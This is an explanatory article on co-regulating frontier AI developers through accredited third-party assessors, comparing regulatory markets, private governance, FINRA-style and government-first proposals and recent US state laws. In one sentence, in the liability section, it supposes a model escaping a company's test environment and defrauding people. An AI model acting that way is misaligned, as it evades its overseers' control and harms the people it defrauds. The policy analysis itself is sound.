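# Co-regulation of AI through accredited third-party assessors

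## What co-regulation means and why it is proposed for AI

Co-regulation is a form of oversight in which the law sets goals and sanctions, and private bodies do defined tasks, such as writing technical standards or checking whether companies comply. Governments have long used it for food, medicine and finance. Legal scholars and AI researchers have proposed it for artificial intelligence since 2019, and several US legislatures took up the idea in 2026.

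Most of these proposals apply to *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. US laws define them by the computing power used to train a single model, typically more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and reserve the heavier duties for developers with large revenues. A frontier developer usually has a *safety framework*, a written set of procedures for finding, measuring and reducing severe risks from its models. The framework might list the dangerous capabilities the company will test for and the steps it will take if a test finds one. The laws mainly cover *catastrophic risk*, the risk of mass casualties or very large damage, and each sets its own threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage,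 from a single incident.

### Between self-regulation and direct regulation

Under self-regulation, an industry writes and polices its own rules, with no legal duty behind them. For example, after a factory fire in 2012 and a factory collapse in 2013 in Bangladesh, the Gap and other American clothing retailers founded an alliance that drew up workplace safety standards. Members wrote the standards into their supply contracts, and the alliance inspected factories for compliance. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) call such efforts useful but incomplete, because the industry is not formally accountable to a public authority for the result.

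Under direct government regulation, the state writes the rules and sends its own inspectors. In American nursing homes, for example, public officials visit the premises, read clinical records and conduct interviews.

Organic food falls between the two. A US federal standard defines what "organic" means, but producers choose and pay private certifiers to inspect them. The state controls the system by setting the standard and requiring certifiers to be accredited. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared thirteen oversight systems, for things ranging from toys to financial statements, and found that they differ in almost every respect, including who picks the auditor, who pays, whether auditors must rotate, and whether the public sees the result. So the term "co-regulation" alone indicates little about how strict a system will be.

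### Regulator, intermediary, target

People usually picture regulation as a relationship between two parties, a regulator (R) and the target (T) whose behaviour it wants to change. Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017), in *Introducing regulatory intermediaries*, add a third, the intermediary (I), and write the relationship as

R → I → T

An intermediary is any actor that works with a regulator, directly or indirectly, to affect the behaviour of the target of regulation. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) engages private auditors to monitor food imports and empowers other private bodies to accredit those auditors. There can therefore be more than one intermediary between the regulator and the target.

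For AI, the target is the developer and the regulator is a government department or an attorney general. The intermediary is an *assessor*, meaning any outside body that evaluates, audits or verifies a developer or its systems. US bills use the name *independent verification organization* (IVO) for an assessor that a government has licensed, designated or approved. In the European Union, a *notified body* is an assessor that a member state has designated to check products against EU law. *Accreditation* is formal confirmation by an authoritative body that an assessor is competent and impartial for a defined task. A *licence* is stronger because the assessor may not do the work without it.

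*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott and Levi-Faur, 2017) describes roles for intermediaries besides checking, including supplying expertise, helping targets put rules into practice, and reporting back to the regulator. Because of this last role, influence also runs from right to left in the diagram. An assessor can tell the regulator that a rule measures the wrong thing, but an assessor can also push for a rule requiring more assessments because it would profit from them. The diagram doesn't show who hires the intermediary. It can be either the regulator or the target, and much of the argument about AI assessors depends on which one it is.

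The checker can even be part of the firm. The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite developed this variant, which he named *enforced self-regulation*. *Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982) describes a system in which the government compels each company to write rules suited to its own circumstances. After citizens' groups have had a chance to comment, an agency approves the rules or sends them back as too weak. Breaking the company's own rules becomes an offence. The company also sets up an independent inspection group. Government inspectors mostly check that this group is independent and tough, and its head commits a crime if they fail to report that management has overruled the group.

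Braithwaite trusted company inspectors with so much because they could inspect more thoroughly than the government. At one Australian drug plant, three inspectors from the company's American headquarters arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for more than a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew in advance. But a company that can inspect itself well may not be willing to, and Braithwaite thought that purely voluntary programmes would fail wherever compliance cost the company real money. He therefore called his model "enforced self-regulation".

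Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, later placed the idea on a scale of escalating intervention, between self-regulation and government command. A regulator starts with gentler methods and moves up if the industry fails to deliver. They argue that the credible threat of harsher methods makes the gentler ones work. California's SB 53 partly resembles enforced self-regulation. A large frontier developer writes its own safety framework, and the state can fine it for breaking that framework. But no agency has to approve the framework first, and Braithwaite's scheme relies on that approval to keep companies from writing themselves easy rules.

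### What kind of check, and by whom

Auditors distinguish three kinds of audit by the auditor's relationship to the company. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own products. In a second-party audit, a contractual partner or someone the partner hires examines them, as when a public agency tests software before buying it. In a third-party audit, the examiner is an ostensibly independent body engaged for the purpose. In 2018, Facebook engaged the nonprofit Business for Social Responsibility to assess the human rights impact of its entry into Myanmar. Journalists and academics who investigate systems uninvited have uncovered some of the worst algorithmic failures, but their work is not conventionally considered auditing.

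Raji and colleagues argue that a third-party audit may be no different in practice from a first-party one if the company selects and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may see, and faces few consequences afterwards.

Checks also differ in what they examine. An *evaluation* tests what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. For example, testers might measure how much a model helps a novice who wants to make a biological weapon. An *audit* is a structured check of whether the developer's practices and claims meet stated criteria. An auditor might check whether the company ran the tests that its safety framework promised and acted on the results. A *certificate* is the document an assessor issues when the criteria are met, so that courts, customers or regulators can rely on the finding without repeating the work.

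A developer may pass an audit even though its model showed a dangerous capability in an evaluation, because the developer found the capability and responded as its framework required. A developer may also earn a certificate by meeting very weak criteria.

Usage is much looser than these definitions. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group in Washington, found that people often use "audit", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, and that the confusion causes practical problems. Bogen's example is red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to make it misbehave. An exercise meant to discover unforeseen harms needs a wide range of testers who can attack the system however they like, while one meant to check whether a particular safeguard holds may need a few specialists and a fixed protocol. Either exercise could satisfy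 a law that simply requires "red-teaming".

### The case for delegation

The most developed argument for handing part of AI oversight to private bodies is *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be among the companies overseen. Hadfield and Clark begin with what they call a technical deficit. Legislators do not know how to write precise rules for AI, and most of the people who might work it out are in industry. Under Canada's toy regulations, a soft toy fails if its fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within one second and the flame travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds. Nobody has written a comparably exact rule for a "fair" or "robust" AI system.

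Hiring those people into government would be hard because industry competes for the same engineers, and Hadfield and Clark doubt that it would be enough. They think public employment gives engineers neither the incentive nor the backing to invent the new oversight tools that AI will need. They noted in their earlier paper that in 2017 Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development, while the entire budget of the US National Science Foundation was about $6 billion. They hope a market in oversight would draw private investment towards checking AI as well as building it.

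Co-regulation is also proposed because AI changes faster than statutes and agency rules. Hadfield and Clark first posted their proposal in December 2019, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model that could do very little by present standards. Several generations of far more capable models appeared before a law journal published the article. Statutes and agency rules take about as long to produce, whereas a private assessor could revise its tests for each new model.

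Another argument is that an assessor working under contract, and bound to secrecy, could learn things that neither outsiders nor officials would. The facts that matter most for safety are often trade secrets, and companies guard them. When researchers at New York University studied how Facebook delivers advertisements, the company sent them a cease-and-desist order. Officials with legal powers can meet resistance too. One drug company executive told Braithwaite that staff had instructions to answer only the questions FDA inspectors asked and to volunteer nothing, while the company's own compliance team could ask anyone anything. All thirteen of the systems that Raji and colleagues compared give the auditor some route to confidential information.

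Hadfield and Clark also claim that their scheme would increase public control compared with existing practice, in which governments leave the details of AI rules to industry standards bodies. The main international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, requires a business to adopt objectives such as fairness but lets the business decide what they mean in practice. Hadfield and Clark call this a democratic deficit, because engineers end up settling political questions. Under their scheme, elected governments would set the outcomes and private bodies would only find ways to reach them, so the political choices would stay with the public.

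### The case against delegation

Opponents doubt that setting goals and carrying them out would stay separate. Van der Heijden (2017) observes in *Brighter and Darker Sides of Intermediation* that once regulators bring intermediaries into a system, the intermediaries tend to expand their own roles out of self-interest. A government that has never run its own tests may find it hard to overrule the body that does. The choice of third party also matters. Braithwaite argues in *Responsive regulation*, a later summary of his theory, that money will capture and corrupt a system with only state and business in it. His remedy, developed with Ian Ayres, was to give power to citizens' associations, which differ from commercial assessors that depend on developers' fees. Hadfield and Clark grant part of this objection. Their model depends on governments being willing to police the assessors, and they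 accept that it cannot create that willingness.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticizes the leading US proposals because developers would typically select and pay the organizations that certify them. Assessors known to be strict could then lose business to lenient ones, and the competition that advocates of delegation expect to raise quality would lower it. The essay proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, rather than having government do the checking, so that whoever judges the risk also stands to lose money by misjudging it.

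Another objection is that even an honest assessor may lack reliable tests. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes AI assessment as an open technical problem. Evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intend, developers cannot foresee every use of a model, and experts disagree about which risks matter most. A certificate based on weak tests might be worse than none, because people would rely on it. Something like this has already happened with face recognition. Clearview AI advertised itself as "100% accurate" under a civil liberties group's test method while it faced legal action in several jurisdictions over how it had obtained its photographs of faces, an issue the test did not cover.

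Advocates can reply that government testers work with the same immature science. Until 2019, the US government's regular tests of face recognition software did not measure differences between demographic groups, so they missed that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. Much of the disagreement is about timing, because Hadfield and Clark expect demand from paying customers to lead to better methods, while their critics want to see the methods before anyone sells certificates based on them.

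### From proposal to legislation

A 2019 paper by Hadfield and Clark, who was then at OpenAI, introduced *regulatory markets* for AI, in which companies must buy oversight from private regulators that a government licenses. Its worked example was commercial drones. Three years later, in "Outsider Oversight", Raji and colleagues examined what audits had achieved in older industries and concluded that audits alone were unlikely to make anyone accountable. They wanted auditors to have guaranteed access and to be neither chosen nor paid by the company they audit. They also wanted a public board to oversee the auditors, like the one the United States created for accountants after the Enron scandal.

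In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire a third-party auditor every year from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. His main objection, which had little to do with auditing, was that the bill singled out models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them.

The idea returned in a different form when Dean Ball, a policy writer, argued for what he called private governance. A nonprofit named Fathom turned his version into model legislation. The bill it backed in California, SB 813, would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private body. It failed in 2026, but by then other legislatures had acted. AI Frontiers reports that Connecticut enacted a pilot that spring that lets the state approve up to five independent verification organizations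 (IVOs), and that Virginia ordered a study of the model. In July, members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in the US House of Representatives. It would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed IVOs to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers.

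## Who sets the rules, who checks and who enforces

Overseeing an AI developer involves five tasks. Someone has to set the acceptable outcome, write technical standards that make the outcome testable, check the developer against those standards, decide whether it passes, and punish it if it fails or cheats.

China's rules for generative AI illustrate the gap between a required outcome and the technical standard used to test for it. A 2023 regulation prohibits these services from promoting terrorism, ethnic hatred or obscenity, among many other things. Developers can't test a model directly against that requirement, so a standards organisation with government authority turned it into numerical thresholds, as Hadfield and Clark describe. A developer must keep at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of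 the first set and no more than 5% of the second. Deciding which subjects are off limits is a political choice, separate from the technical work of writing good test questions.

One body can also test a model while another decides whether the results are acceptable. For example, a tester might report that a model helped novices through three steps of making a toxin, and leave someone else to decide whether three is too many.

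Proposals for AI differ widely on who sets the rules, who checks compliance and who enforces them. Suppose an assessor finds that a model about to be released gives useful help to people trying to make a biological weapon. The assessor thinks the safeguards are too weak, and the developer disagrees. Someone must decide whether the release goes ahead, and on what standard. In the United States in 2026, the White House has often made that decision. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, writes in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on "unspecified criteria".

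### Competing private regulators

In Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets, the government sets the outcomes that private regulators must achieve. For self-driving cars, a government might set a maximum accident rate, or a looser principle such as maintaining public confidence in road safety. Companies and nonprofits then apply for licences to regulate the carmakers, and each applicant must show that its methods achieve the government's outcome. Every carmaker must hire one of the licensed regulators. The regulator's powers to impose requirements, monitor the cars and collect fines come partly from its contract with the carmaker and partly from the government. It might use machine learning on vehicle data to spot risky driving before it causes a crash.

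The regulators compete on cost and efficiency, but they are not supposed to do so by tolerating more accidents, because a regulator that misses the government's target risks losing its licence. The government therefore has to measure results. It could track how much the cars each regulator oversees contribute to accidents or, in banking, audit a random sample of transactions for money laundering.

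Each government could decide for itself which methods to accept. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven private regulators of face recognition software. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the software in use, and one convenes jury-like panels to judge whether the software treats different groups fairly. Canada might license all seven, Japan all except the one that uses panels, and the United Arab Emirates all except the three that audit data. A software company would then choose a regulator according to where it wanted to sell.

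Their worked example for frontier AI is red-teaming for biological weapons. In it, the government appoints an expert group to license red-teaming companies, and every frontier developer must hire one. The companies' work has to justify "high confidence" that a model would not help non-state groups produce certain toxins, even if those groups attacked its safeguards with the best known methods. The expert group decides what counts as high confidence and can revise that standard as it evaluates the companies' work.

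If the developer and the red-teaming company disagree about a release, the red-teaming company decides, using methods that the expert group has accepted. The expert group judges the company's methods and performance and does not rule on each model. But the developer can switch to another licensed company. Hadfield and Clark want switching to be fairly easy, since red-teaming companies would otherwise have little reason to improve.

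The scheme suits frequent harms, such as car accidents, better than rare catastrophes. A government can count crashes, but an attack with a toxin that AI helped to make may happen once or never, so a regulator's record would be weak evidence of how well it does its job. Mark Thomas, a law student at Harvard, makes a related objection in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026). He argues that the expert group would have to develop and run its own tests to check whether the red-teaming companies' results were valid, duplicating their work. He would prefer that one body do the audits itself, or that auditors follow procedures that are easier to verify.

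Frontier AI may also have too few developers for this kind of market. Hadfield and Clark concede that competition between regulators will be hard to sustain if only two or three companies develop a particular type of AI, because each regulator needs several clients and must be at risk of losing them. Thomas estimates that there are perhaps a dozen frontier developers, which might support only a few regulators.

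### Voluntary certification in exchange for legal protection

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) keeps the competing private regulators but lets developers choose whether to join. A legislature creates a commission, which licenses private bodies. Each body publishes safety and security standards, certifies the developers that meet them, and audits each one every year.

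In return, a certified developer gains protection from tort liability (lawsuits over wrongful injury or damage) when other people misuse its models. If a criminal used a model to empty someone's bank account, the victim could sue the criminal but not the developer. The protection would not cover a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as when a model escapes the company's test environment and starts defrauding people.

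Ball wants the commission to have strong powers over a narrow area. Its members would include officials such as the director of NIST, the US government's standards agency, as well as appointees of Congress and the president. The commission could license private bodies, investigate them and revoke their licences, but it would have no broad power to make rules. Government would therefore set only the general goal in law, which is to prevent physical injury and loss of property, and each private body would work out what a careful developer should do to meet it.

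To prevent a race to the bottom, in which developers flock to the most lenient body, Ball relies mainly on making a body's members share the consequences of its failures. Suppose Company A and Company B both join a lax body, and one of B's poorly supervised models causes a major harm. The commission can revoke the body's licence, and both companies then lose their legal protection, even if A did nothing wrong. This gives developers a reason to avoid lax bodies. Ball also wants the commission to audit and relicense each body periodically, and to license only bodies that have shown they are independent of industry. He suggests that staff might have to sell their shares in AI companies.

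Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and expects the commission to use it only for serious misconduct. A somewhat lax body might then have little to fear. The commission might also hesitate to strip several of the country's largest AI companies of protection at once. Ball hopes that small bodies will serve niches such as open-weight models, but Thomas points out that members of a body that small would put little pressure on each other.

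Nobody in Ball's scheme could stop the disputed release. The private body could withdraw the developer's certificate for failing its published standards, but the developer could apply to another body, or release the model anyway and risk being sued. If someone later used the model to cause harm, a judge and jury might have to decide whether the developer had been careless. Ball proposed his scheme partly to keep that question away from judges and juries, who have no particular expertise in AI.

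The assessor might not even have a formal chance to object. Ball wants oversight to apply to companies rather than individual models, because developers now update their models almost weekly. The yearly audit he proposes could find that a company's release procedures were poor, but perhaps only after the company had used them several times.

### One industry-funded body

American stockbrokers answer to a single private regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is called a *self-regulatory organisation*, but a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it, so it counts as co-regulation under the definitions used here.

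Thomas describes how FINRA works. Every brokerage firm must join, so FINRA has more than 3,000 members. Their fees provide most of its $1.3 billion budget, which is nearly as large as the SEC's. FINRA writes rules, examines firms and investigates suspected violations. It can fine a firm, suspend it or permanently bar it from the business. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. Minor rule changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes need the SEC's approval after public comment, and often take a few months.

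In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he suggests that industry provide most of the money and that the board include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. The body would write the tests and run those on national security with federal agencies and the US National Labs. It would also decide which models count as frontier models based on their benchmark scores, so a model that used little computing power could qualify.

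Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body might update the tests every quarter. It would consult developers on the early tests but later write tests they had not seen, so that they could not tune their models to pass. If the danger grew serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers.

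While the scheme was voluntary, the developer would decide whether the disputed release went ahead, and the body could only advise. Once passing became compulsory, the body would decide, using standards it had written itself. Hassabis does not name a supervising agency or say who would hear a developer's appeal, as the SEC does for brokers. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, instead wants a federal agency, modelled on the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block releases from its first day.

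Within days, three policy researchers replied to Hassabis through the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Two of them had been senior AI officials at the National Security Agency and NIST. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, accept that a FINRA-style body could work but would separate three functions that Hassabis combines:

- **Specifications.** Only neutral money, with none from AI companies, would pay for the work of defining "safe" and "tested".
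- **Infrastructure.** Industry would pay for shared testing tools, so that people could compare results from different evaluators.
- **Evaluation.** Institutions with a record of serving the public would test the models. One pairing they suggest is RAND, a research organisation with long experience of classified work, and CDT, the civil liberties group.

They would also cover funding and model access in the same multiyear agreements, so that a developer could not quietly withdraw either. Developers currently grant access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements, so an assessor who objects to one release may not see the next.

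FINRA has never had to handle dangerous findings. A report on how a model helps with a biological weapon could help someone build one, and a body with early access to every developer's models would be a valuable target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues want to decide in advance who may see what. Ratings would be unclassified, findings would be shared confidentially with the developer, and details of dangerous capabilities would be classified. They also want the body to state plainly that its early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence. This honesty would give a developer an obvious argument against any decision to block a release.

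Critics have attacked the balance between industry and government from opposite directions. In an essay for the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, Steele (2026) draws on the history of financial crises to argue that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, worries more about a regulator under White House control and prefers independent standard-setting and auditing.

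It is unclear how much the government would supervise such a body in practice. Officials circulated a draft executive order to create one, but the effort lost momentum, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In September, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) said the three companies were reportedly planning their own body on FINRA's model. In October, the White House set up a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported that Clayton may let industry leaders establish a self-regulatory organisation. Such an organisation would be ordinary self-regulation unless a public authority could change its rules and overrule its decisions.

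### Developers overseeing one another

Thomas's own proposal also borrows from FINRA, but it gives developers a larger role in running the body and government a clearer power to overrule them. Congress would create a supervising agency and require every frontier developer to join an industry body. He suggests the Frontier Model Forum, which every major developer except Elon Musk's xAI already belongs to. Each developer would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors acceptable to the agency. Safety researchers on loan from the developers would help write the rules. The agency would have the final say over rules and penalties, partly because the US Constitution limits how much public power Congress can hand to private bodies.

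His main argument is that a rule binding every developer removes the competitive disadvantage of safety testing. A developer that spends longer on testing releases its models later and may lose customers and investors. Anthropic dropped a safety commitment in 2026, explaining that unilateral promises made little sense if its competitors were "blazing ahead". Rivals who agreed on such a rule privately might break antitrust law, so Congress would have to authorise the agreement.

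Thomas describes a case very like the disputed release, in which a model scores above a fixed threshold on a test of biological risk. The industry body's written rules, which developers helped to draft, then require the developer to submit results from further tests. If those results are inadequate, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. If the developer releases the model anyway, the industry body can suspend it and impose fines that carry the force of federal law. If the industry body does nothing, the agency could sue to suspend the model, but only if Congress had given it the power.

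Under this arrangement, a developer's competitors help govern the body that judges its model. They might be too hard on a rival, or they might all agree to go easy on one another. Stock dealers once did something like going easy on one another. In 1994 two economists showed that Nasdaq dealers rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit margins wide. The industry's own regulator had not stopped them, and the SEC later required that regulator to have more outsiders on its board. Thomas argues that a dozen AI developers would be easier to watch than thousands of brokers. He also admits that such a small membership concentrates power, and he wants strong protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to intervene.

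American nuclear utilities oversee one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which no government agency supervises. They founded it in 1979, after a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Thomas notes that direct regulation and insurance had both failed to prevent the accident. The industry's information sharing had failed too. Eighteen months before a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a similar one had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators there dealt with it in time, but nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

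A team of INPO staff and experienced people on loan from other utilities visits each nuclear plant about every two years and spends about two weeks watching how the plant's staff work. INPO then rates the plant on a scale from 1, the best, to 5. It does not publish the ratings, but the utilities' chief executives learn each other's ratings at a yearly meeting. A poor rating can also raise a utility's insurance premiums.

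The chief executives had good reason to care about safety at each other's plants. After Three Mile Island, the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), ordered expensive changes at reactors across the country and paused new operating licences. Federal law also makes all reactor owners contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance. A careful utility could therefore lose a lot of money because of a careless one. The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

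Even so, INPO has needed the NRC's backing. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the utility a scathing letter about its management, and the utility's top executives left the following year. If a utility disagrees with INPO about whether a plant is safe to run, INPO can embarrass the utility and appeal to its board, but only the NRC can order the plant to shut down.

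AI developers are less exposed to each other's mistakes than the utilities were. Most American utilities in the 1980s were local monopolies, so they could help one another without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers, and one of them might gain when a rival's model fails in public. A large enough disaster would probably bring restrictions on all of them, as Three Mile Island did for utilities. But no equivalent law makes one AI developer pay for another's accident, and AI has not yet had an accident that frightened the whole industry into acting together. Thomas therefore relies on compulsory membership and fines, rather than the shared fear that motivated the utilities, to make AI developers cooperate.

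### Government examiners first

Unlike the FRONTIER Act, ARI's plan would start with public officials, because ARI thinks there is no healthy market in private verifiers. The plan would apply only to developers that have trained, or started training, a model using at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

Each of these developers would write its own safety framework, but a federal regulator would set minimum standards for it. The regulator would revise the standards on a fixed cycle, using developers' published commitments, the government's own analysis and independent research. Technical requirements could change as safety science improved, but no change could lower the public's margin of safety.

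ARI separates *compliance assurance*, which checks whether a developer follows its own framework, from *adequacy assurance*, which checks whether the framework meets the federal minimum. It would eventually let private verifiers work on compliance, since they would be comparing the developer's conduct with a fixed text. It would never delegate judgements of adequacy, because these influence what the government requires next.

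The work of examining AI developers would shift in three phases. At first, government examiners would do all of it. One team would test a developer's models while another monitored its practices, much as the Federal Reserve keeps standing teams to supervise the largest banks. Later, each developer would face two examinations for each type of risk, one by the government and one by an accredited verifier of its own choosing. In the final phase, a verifier assigned by the government would take over most of the government's examinations.

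The regulator would make these changes separately for each type of risk, and only after certifying that enough accredited verifiers existed. For example, private verifiers might examine how a developer handles the risk of cyberattacks while the government alone still examined how it handles the risk of biological weapons. If the market never became good enough, the government would continue the examinations itself. ARI also wants rules on fees, staff movement and rotation to keep the verifiers independent.

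Unusually, ARI would add private verifiers because it doubts that government could handle the number of examinations as developers and models multiply. Hadfield and Clark want them because they doubt that government can build the necessary tools, whereas ARI thinks government can and must keep that expertise. Under ARI's plan, government would therefore always do some examinations of every type, to keep its examiners' skills up to date and to have results to compare with the private ones.

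In the disputed release, the government would decide whether the safeguards met the federal minimum, and the developer would have to stop further development or deployment until the dispute was resolved. If no existing standard covered the danger, senior officials could order an emergency halt. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence that severe harm was occurring or imminent. If two verifiers reached markedly different conclusions, the regulator would investigate, and a verifier that had acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation.

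ARI and Ball differ most over what happens while a dispute with the assessor is unresolved. Ball would let the model go on sale, exposing the public to harm if the assessor turns out to be right. ARI would make the developer wait, even though the assessor may turn out to be wrong. ARI's approach makes more sense for irreversible harms. But it would let an overcautious assessor hold up a harmless model, and ARI sets no deadline for settling an ordinary dispute.

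### What every model leaves with government

The table shows who would do each task. It includes the nuclear industry for comparison.

| Model | Sets the acceptable outcome | Writes technical standards | Checks | Decides who passes | Punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets (Hadfield and Clark) | Government | Competing licensed regulators | The regulator the developer hires | The same regulator | The regulator fines developers; government can revoke its licence |
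| Private governance (Ball) | Legislature, in general terms | Competing licensed bodies | The body the developer joins | The same body | The body withdraws legal protection; courts award damages; a commission can revoke the body's licence |
| FINRA-style body (Hassabis) | The standards body, under federal oversight | The standards body | The standards body, with federal agencies and National Labs | The developer at first, later the standards body | Not specified, though failing would eventually bar a model from the US market |
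| Supervised mutual oversight (Thomas) | Congress and a supervising agency | The industry body, with the agency's approval | The industry body or outside auditors | The industry body, subject to the agency | The industry body, with the agency as a backstop |
| Nuclear power | NRC sets the legal minimum; INPO aims higher | NRC and INPO, separately | NRC and INPO, separately | NRC decides whether a plant may run; INPO rates it | NRC, plus pressure from other utilities |
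| Government first (ARI) | Government | Government sets minimum standards; developers write frameworks | Government, later with accredited verifiers | Government | Government |

In all five AI proposals, government keeps some authority over the private bodies and provides the legal force behind the most serious penalties. Government has no such authority over INPO, but as Peach Bottom showed, INPO still depends on a regulator that can close a plant.

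The proposals agree much less about who should set the acceptable outcome, even though co-regulation is supposed to leave that choice to the public. Hassabis's standards body would write the tests and set the pass mark, so it would in effect choose how much risk the public should accept. Regulatory markets formally leave the choice to government, but the expert group that interprets "high confidence" would make much of it. One expert might accept a 1% chance that a model's safeguards would fail, and another might insist on 0.01%. Better tests could help them estimate the chance, but not decide which figure is acceptable.

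## What makes developers submit to assessment

An outside assessor usually can't test an unreleased model or read a developer's internal records unless the developer agrees. Developers may refuse because an assessment costs money, takes engineers' time, and may uncover a fault that delays a release or helps someone win a lawsuit. US governments have tried to overcome this reluctance by ordering developers to hire auditors, offering certified developers an advantage in court, and persuading developers to make a public pledge. By early December 2026, no audit had come due under any of these approaches.

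### Legal duty

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The framework must describe the developer's approach to using outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require the developer to use any.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind the law. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so California trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies have the power to verify their claims. The law is partly a way to gather evidence, because legislators may entrench bad policies if they act too early and leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait too long.

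So far, verification is the weaker half of this bargain. If a developer reported spending three weeks testing a model for biological risks but had spent only three days, an official reading the published report could not tell. An employee might speak up, and SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but an auditor with access to the test logs could find the discrepancy without a whistleblower. The Carnegie report concludes that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

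Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start in 2028. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a record of the bill's progress, shows that it sat idle for about a year until senators began amending it in May 2026. It then met little opposition, passing the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to none before the end of that month.

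Illinois requires audits only of "large frontier developers". California reserves that term for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a start-up with a very capable model and few customers would fall outside it. Under the Illinois law, each large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and update it every year. An independent third party then audits the developer. The law also sets rules on what the auditor may see, how long the developer must keep the results, and what the public may read. The state can seek civil penalties for violations, but members of the public can't sue under the law.

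The auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework. Suppose Developer A promises to run two tests for biological risk before each release and runs both, while Developer B promises ten and runs nine. The auditor would find that only A had complied, even though B tested its model much more thoroughly. This kind of audit could encourage developers to promise less.

SB 315 limits that temptation by listing subjects that every framework must cover, including cybersecurity, outside evaluations and the risks from models that a developer uses only internally. The frameworks are also public, so critics can point out the weak ones. But a clean audit doesn't show that a framework is strict enough, and ARI wants government to make that judgement.

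New York may follow Illinois. Its RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Two pending bills, S10373 in the Senate and A11636 in the Assembly, would add third-party verification. The Senate bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), details how a compliance audit could work.

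Each year, the verifier would report whether the developer had followed its framework and describe any breaches. It would also identify passages too vague to check, which would make it harder for a developer to pass by making vague promises. The verifier would examine whether the developer had lawful grounds for blacking out parts of its published documents, and compare its findings with what the developer had told the public and officials about catastrophic risk.

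The developer would have to give the verifier unredacted copies of its published documents, everything it had submitted to the state under the RAISE Act, and any other material the verifier reasonably needed. It could not make the verifier's pay depend on the result, and neither company could have a financial stake in the other. The developer could otherwise choose any verifier until 2029, but after that it would have to choose one the state had accredited.

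The verifier would publish a summary of the result within 60 days, leaving out trade secrets and anything that could endanger security. The developer would keep the full report for at least five years and show it to the state on request, but the state could withhold it from people who asked for public records. Because officials would have to ask for the full report, they might miss a serious breach unless something in the summary led them to request it.

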